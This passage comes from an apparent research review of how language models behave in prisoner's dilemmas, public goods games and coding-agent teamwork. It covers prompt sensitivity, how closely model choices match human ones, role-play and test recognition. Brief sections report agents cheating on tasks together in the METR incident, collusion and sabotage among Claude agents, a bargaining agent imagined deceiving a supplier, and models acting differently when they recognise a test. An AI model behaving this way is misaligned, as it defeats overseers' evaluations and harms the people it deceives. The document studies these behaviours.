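Other changes that leave the rules untouched can also have large effects. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points for Qwen3 14B and 40 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Most effects were smaller. Presenting the same information differently had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content, such as a new persona or a moral description of the moves.

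Han and colleagues found that the payoff scale and the language of the prompt affect cooperation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to test such variations before drawing conclusions. A result that holds across several versions of a prompt is a better guide to behaviour in a new setting, though none of these checks involves a real task.

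### Matching human behaviour

If a model chose as people do across many games, researchers could use decades of human experiments to predict its behaviour. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with more than 500 people who played at a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. The researchers kept R at 10 and P at 5, and varied S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, which produced 121 single-round games, including prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken.

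They calculated how often each model cooperated in each game and compared this with the human rate. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rates rose and fell together perfectly. The last column shows the typical difference between the two rates in a single game (the square root of the mean squared difference).

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
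| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Llama came closest to the human pattern. Qwen was closer to the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93, and Mistral resembled neither. Comparing only the overall averages would have been misleading, because the equilibrium's 50% is nearer to the human average than Llama's 40%, but the equilibrium predicts human behaviour in individual games less well than Llama does.

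When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-word choice, its answers looked almost random. Llama matched human behaviour only after they revised the instructions, led it through the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to filter out answers with faulty logic. The human results were already available, so some of the match may come from these adjustments.

They reply to the memorisation objection by noting that the three models played very differently despite being trained on similar text. They also published Llama's predictions for 320 new games and a plan to test those predictions on people. That experiment would be a much stronger test than matching known results.

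#### The same model in another experiment

Llama 3.1 8B looked much less human in Bin Tareaf's experiments. It cooperated 94% of the time in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game, its contributions rose from 55% to 97% of its points, while people's typically fall from about 50% to 15%. Eight of the eleven models with complete results in that game matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. People usually contribute more when they can punish others, but four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare contributed less.

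None of the twelve models cooperated at a rate within the 20 to 50% range that Bin Tareaf gives for people in the prisoner's dilemma. This is weaker evidence than the trend in contributions, because people's cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs and on their experience. For example, Embrey and colleagues found first-round cooperation near 90% in one repeated game.

#### Matching choices without matching motives

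A model could match people's cooperation rates exactly without sharing their motives. Players in the Barcelona experiment fell into five types. About 17% always cooperated, and 12% followed no clear rule. Another 20% cooperated only if R was greater than T, 21% only if S was greater than P, and 30% only if S was at least as large as T.

None of those conditions holds in a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone followed their type's rule and the 12% chose at random, cooperation would be 17% plus half of 12%, or 23%. A single model that cooperated at random 23% of the time, or a selfish player who made occasional mistakes, would produce the same average. But the group, the random model and the selfish player would behave differently elsewhere. Someone who always cooperates would do so again in the next game, while a selfish player would cooperate less as mistakes reduced their payoff more.

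### Points that buy nothing

Models receive no real rewards in these games, and Perrault and Wilder point out that money might not motivate them even if they could own it. Experiments therefore rely on models treating the rewards in the scenario as if they were real. A model's choice may reflect its prediction of what a character in that situation would do, which would help explain why adding a persona or a single sentence can change cooperation so much.

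Role-play can still have real effects. If a company gives an agent a budget and tells it to bargain hard, the agent may deceive a supplier because it is playing a ruthless buyer. The supplier then loses as much as if the agent had wanted the money for itself. Perrault and Wilder argue that once models can affect the real world, "the behavior itself is ultimately what counts".

Role-play makes prediction harder. If a model's choice depends on the role it infers, a game predicts its behaviour well only in situations that suggest the same role. Perrault and Wilder propose training models to value a fictional currency, though nobody knows whether this would produce more reliable results than asking them to imagine one. Perrault and Wilder also expect future models to have steadier dispositions, because developers want agents that can work for long periods, like employees.

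### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently if it realizes that researchers are testing it. Some models in Perrault and Wilder's experiment mentioned the possibility of a test, but a model can recognize its situation without saying so. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube examined the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B during a prisoner's dilemma and repeatedly found traces of words such as "strategy" and the Chinese for "some players". They infer that the model recognized an economic game. This is unsurprising because the prompt described one, and it does not show that the model suspected a test.

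Games may overstate or understate how much a model cooperates elsewhere, because the model may recognise the game. It might cooperate more than usual if it treats the game as a test of its ethics, or give the textbook answer and defect if it treats the game as a textbook problem. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, one model cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating was always its most probable answer when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task.

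Making a test more realistic reduces this problem but makes it harder to tell why a model made a choice. Perrault and Wilder call for experiments that compare the same models in simple and realistic settings, to find out when behaviour in one predicts behaviour in the other.

### Agents at work

Software projects provide some evidence from realistic tasks. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes an experiment with pairs of coding agents. Each agent wrote part of a program and could message its partner. The two parts overlapped, so conflicts were likely. The researchers then merged the parts and tested the result.

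CooperBench's own project summary reports that pairs of agents succeeded on 25% of 652 tasks, about half the rate of a single agent doing all the work. The paired agents used up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced conflicts between their changes but not the number of failures. The summary attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to problems with commitments and 26% to poor communication.

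These agents shared a goal and gained nothing by defecting, so their failures are weak evidence about their social preferences. But the failures show that a high cooperation rate in a game would not be enough to predict good teamwork. A player in a prisoner's dilemma only picks one of two moves, while a programmer has to work out what a partner is changing and keep to what they agreed.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with clear inputs and outputs, but they struggle to work with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Anthropic found collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

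Agents can also cooperate in harmful ways. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident organised joint projects to cheat on their tasks, and how some seemed to give up their own chance of success for the group.

### The newest models

As of early December 2026, no published study of social dilemmas appears to have tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The closest evidence on Claude Fable 5.2 is an experiment by Perrault and Wilder in which its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, often gave up credits and its preferred tasks to benefit other models. Another study tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, but only in games where all players share the same reward.

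In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each model could improve its program only by having the program play with copies of itself. The researchers then paired programs that the same model had written in separate sessions. One game was Overcooked V2, in which two players prepare and deliver meals together. Across its six kitchen layouts, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged between 137 and 211 points with unfamiliar partners, and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged between 130 and 218. The best of the earlier training methods in the comparison averaged no more than 112 on any layout.

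GPT-6 Astra probably didn't succeed by remembering the layouts, since it couldn't name any of the six. Chirra and colleagues also got good results on layouts they had designed themselves. Earlier research found that older models, including GPT-5.2, coordinated poorly even in simple tasks, but those models had to write their programs in one attempt. The improvement may therefore come partly from being able to test and revise the programs.

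These results suggest that newer agents may have less trouble coordinating than earlier ones. They don't show whether the newest models would give up anything for another player, because no player in these games can gain at another's expense. Older models' choices aren't a reliable guide to this either, because cooperation can change sharply between versions, as it did between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Affonso's study.
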